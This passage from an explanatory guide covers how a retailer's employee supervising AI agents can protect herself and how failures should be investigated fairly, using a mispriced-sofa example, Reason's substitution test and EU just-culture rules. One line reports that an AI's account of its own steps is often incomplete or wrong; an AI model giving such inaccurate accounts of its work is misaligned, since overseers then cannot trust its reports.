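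Under this version, the retailer could still fairly discipline her for skipping the reviews, ignoring an alert she had seen or recording a review she hadn't done. The clause doesn't bind customers, who could still try to sue her, but it settles who pays if they succeed. A local lawyer should check the last item, since indemnity law varies. The figures in the third item need regular updating, because agents can easily double their output while she can't.

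### Asking from a weak position

An employee who needs the job may not get most of this. A list of the agents, access to the logs, a working stop control and an accurate description of the reviews cost the company almost nothing, and a manager would find it awkward to explain a refusal. Extra staff, a right to refuse new agents and an indemnity are expensive and much harder to get. A union or works council has a better chance of winning them than one employee does.

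If the company won't change the clause, she can send her manager a short email: "I understand that I will review about 100 of the agents' 200 consequential actions a day, and that the rest go ahead after automatic checks. Please tell me if you expect something different." An unanswered email probably won't change her contract, but it is evidence of what the company knew.

She may not be able to refuse the role without losing her job. Even if she accepts it on bad terms, she should never record a review she hasn't done. If the approval screen offers only a button marked "reviewed and approved", she can ask for a second button or write in the comment field that she checked a sample.

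### What to write down

The Data & Society primer by Passi and Singh ends with three recommendations to organisations that deploy agents. One is to secure audit rights before adopting a product, including access to logs, independent assessment and rules on how long the vendor keeps data. Without these rights, an investigation may depend on the vendor's goodwill. Organisations should also define in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases where an agent reaches an acceptable result by an unacceptable method.

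Next, Passi and Singh recommend giving whoever oversees agents enough time, training and staff, and treating oversight as part of the job, not as an extra on top of a full workload. Organisations should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records, demand that it redo work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Finally, they want oversight at several levels, with controls for individuals, review practices for teams, and audits for organisations. Nobody has tested whether these proposals reduce failures. The proposals also don't specify how much time or how many staff are enough, so each organisation has to work that out.

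For the retailer, the most useful records are dated copies of the register and permissions, the agents' actions, the alerts, and what the supervisor's screen showed when she approved something. The retailer should also record her disagreements. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect quoted by People Managing People, says companies usually record the final outcome when a person overrides an AI, but not always the disagreement. The article suggests counting overrides over six months. A count of zero could mean the agents are excellent or that nobody dares to object, and planting errors can help the retailer find out which is true.

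Written warnings of overload matter most when the supervisor and her managers later disagree about what they knew. A specific warning is harder to dismiss than "We need more people." For example, she could write that the agents proposed 90 deletions and price changes on Monday instead of the usual 50, that she reviewed all 90 but only 10 refunds, and that she needs two more hours of a colleague's time each day. The company should keep the reply with the warning, or record that no one replied.

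A warning can also count against the person who sends it, because it shows that she knew about the danger. Her approval records need to be consistent with the warning. If she tells her manager that she can't review everything and then marks everything as reviewed, both records can be used as evidence against her.

### After a failure

Suppose a supervisor approves an agent's price change that lists 300 sofas at €89 instead of €890, and customers buy dozens before anyone notices. The retailer should stop the agent without resetting it and copy everything that might disappear, including the logs, the agent's instructions, its permissions that day and the version of the AI model. It should immediately ask the vendor for any records only the vendor holds. Someone other than the supervisor or her manager should do the copying.

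Asking the agent to explain its actions is a poor substitute for these records. Passi and Singh note that an AI's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Investigators can then reconstruct what the supervisor could see at each moment. Suppose the log shows that a supplier's price file arrived at 14:05 with a digit missing from 300 prices, and that the agent proposed applying it at 14:07. The supervisor's screen showed the message "Update 340 prices from supplier file" and the first ten prices, which were all correct. She approved the update at 14:10. An alert about unusual sales appeared at 14:20, but it was thirty-first in a list of forty, and she didn't reach it until 15:00.

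All the wrong prices were in the log before she approved them, but none were on her screen. The Aerospace Corporation (2023), an American research organisation that works on space programmes, warns in a presentation on just culture against confusing data that was available with data people could observe. It also warns against claiming that someone could have caught a problem months earlier by reviewing the data. Such claims ignore the other problems people were dealing with at the time, and rely on knowing afterwards which data mattered.

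### The substitution test

The supervisor could have clicked a link to see all 340 prices. Whether she was careless depends partly on whether a competent colleague would have clicked it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) recommends a **substitution test** devised by Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone from the same field with similar qualifications and experience, then ask whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming the person only hides the faults of the system. Reason adds that investigators can ask the person's peers whether they are sure they wouldn't have made the same mistake.

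The retailer could turn this into an actual experiment by showing five comparable team leaders the same screen, mixed in with a normal day's reviews. If four of them approved the change, it would be hard to call the supervisor careless. If all five caught it, the result would be less clear, because people who know they are being tested tend to be more careful. The test would also be unfair unless the team leaders had the same workload and interruptions as the supervisor.

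Reason applies the substitution test only after investigators have asked whether the person intended the harm, was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a safety procedure. If the person broke a procedure, they then ask whether it was available, workable, intelligible and correct. This order matters for mass signing. Another employee in Jeffrey Stephan's job at GMAC might well have signed the affidavits too, so the substitution test alone could excuse him. But investigators would first consider that he had knowingly sworn to something untrue.

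A person who fails the test isn't necessarily to blame, because they may have lacked training. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to a rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. A properly trained technician would probably have done the work differently, but this one was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason considers the error mostly the system's fault. Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. The Finnish transport regulator Traficom publishes a decision chart derived from Reason's.

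Investigators should apply the same test to managers. If most heads of operations would have refused to give one person thirty agents to oversee, the manager who did so should have to explain that decision.

### Just culture

Reason's questions are part of an approach called **just culture**, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are grossly negligent or deliberately break the rules. It is law in European aviation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. In return, employers may not treat employees worse because of what a report says, whether they made it or are only mentioned in it.

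The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Overlooking one bad price update would fall far short of this, but recording hundreds of reviews that never took place might well count as wilful misconduct.

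To keep safety inquiries separate from discipline, the regulation requires each organisation to appoint people to handle reports independently, and it bars anyone from using the reports to attribute blame or liability. It does so because people who expect punishment stop reporting. Sidney Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) cites a 50 percent fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began switching off their cockpit recorders after prosecutors gained access to the recorder from a fatal crash in 1995.

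Protecting staff from discipline seems to encourage them to report incidents. British Airways told its staff that it wouldn't normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and Reason writes that the number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. But the reporting system was new in 1990, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

The regulation doesn't cover office software, but the retailer could adopt similar rules. One team could investigate how the failure happened and another could decide on discipline. The second team could see the logs but not what the supervisor told the first. In a small company, someone from outside could investigate the failure. The retailer shouldn't promise the supervisor complete secrecy, since a court might order it to hand over her account.

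### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that just culture policies treat a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as if it already existed. Somebody has to decide what counts as "reasonable care" or a "normal standard", usually after the outcome is known. Dekker therefore thinks that who draws the line matters more than where it is. If the supervisor's own managers draw it, they are judging a failure they may have helped to cause. In an interview published by the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, Dekker says that American organisations typically use just culture to hold employees accountable.

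*Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers* (Schuit and Scott, 2021), a survey of 291 pilots and 41 managers, gives this some support. Only 49 percent of the managers said they were clear about where the line was for pilots, compared with 71 percent of the pilots. Only about half of each group thought their airline held all pilots to the same standards, although 83 percent of pilots and 92 percent of managers said it had a just culture. Most of the respondents worked for two European airlines, and the sample of managers is small. But if managers are unsure where the line is, pilots can't safely assume they know.

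Better legal wording may not solve this. The European Commission reviewed the regulation's just culture rules and reported difficulties in applying them. Langejan (2023), in *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, considers it unrealistic to expect a single European understanding of the boundary.

Definitions can settle an easy case, such as a false record of a review, but Dekker is right that they can't settle hard ones, such as whether the supervisor should have opened the full price list. For those, Dekker suggests using a safety department outside the normal chain of command and involving people who do the same job. A declaration from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) similarly advises organisations to state in their rules who helps decide whether behaviour was unacceptable. The retailer could appoint a panel of another agent supervisor, someone from IT and an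 outsider, and exclude anyone who set the size of the fleet.

Who gets blamed for a failure can depend on whether the investigation is independent. When an Air New Zealand aircraft flew into a volcano, the chief inspector of air accidents blamed the pilots. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, a second, independent inquiry under Justice Peter Mahon blamed the airline, which the state owned at the time.

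### Signs that an inquiry is making a crumple zone

A supervisor, a lawyer or a board member reading a draft report can look for several warning signs:

- The draft gives "user error" as the cause before anyone has examined permissions and workload. Amazon used that term for the Kiro outage without saying who had configured the permissions.
- The timeline begins with the supervisor's approval and leaves out the decisions about how many agents she would oversee and what her screen would show.
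- The draft describes what was in the logs but not what she could see.
- The investigators interviewed her but nobody who set the permissions, chose the product or decided on staffing.
- They compared her conduct with the written procedure and never asked how her colleagues do the same work.
- Her warnings of overload are missing, or the draft mentions them without management's replies.
- The investigators report to a manager whose decisions they should be examining.
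- Every recommendation concerns her, such as retraining or dismissal, and nothing changes in the system.

A draft with several of these signs needs more work, though none of them proves that the supervisor is blameless. An investigator may write "user error" too early and still be right, and a supervisor who missed the agents' alerts because they were watching television can't blame a badly designed screen. The retailer can ask whether the same failure could easily happen again if a competent colleague replaced the supervisor and nothing else changed. In the sofa case it could, because the next supervisor would see the same ten correct prices.
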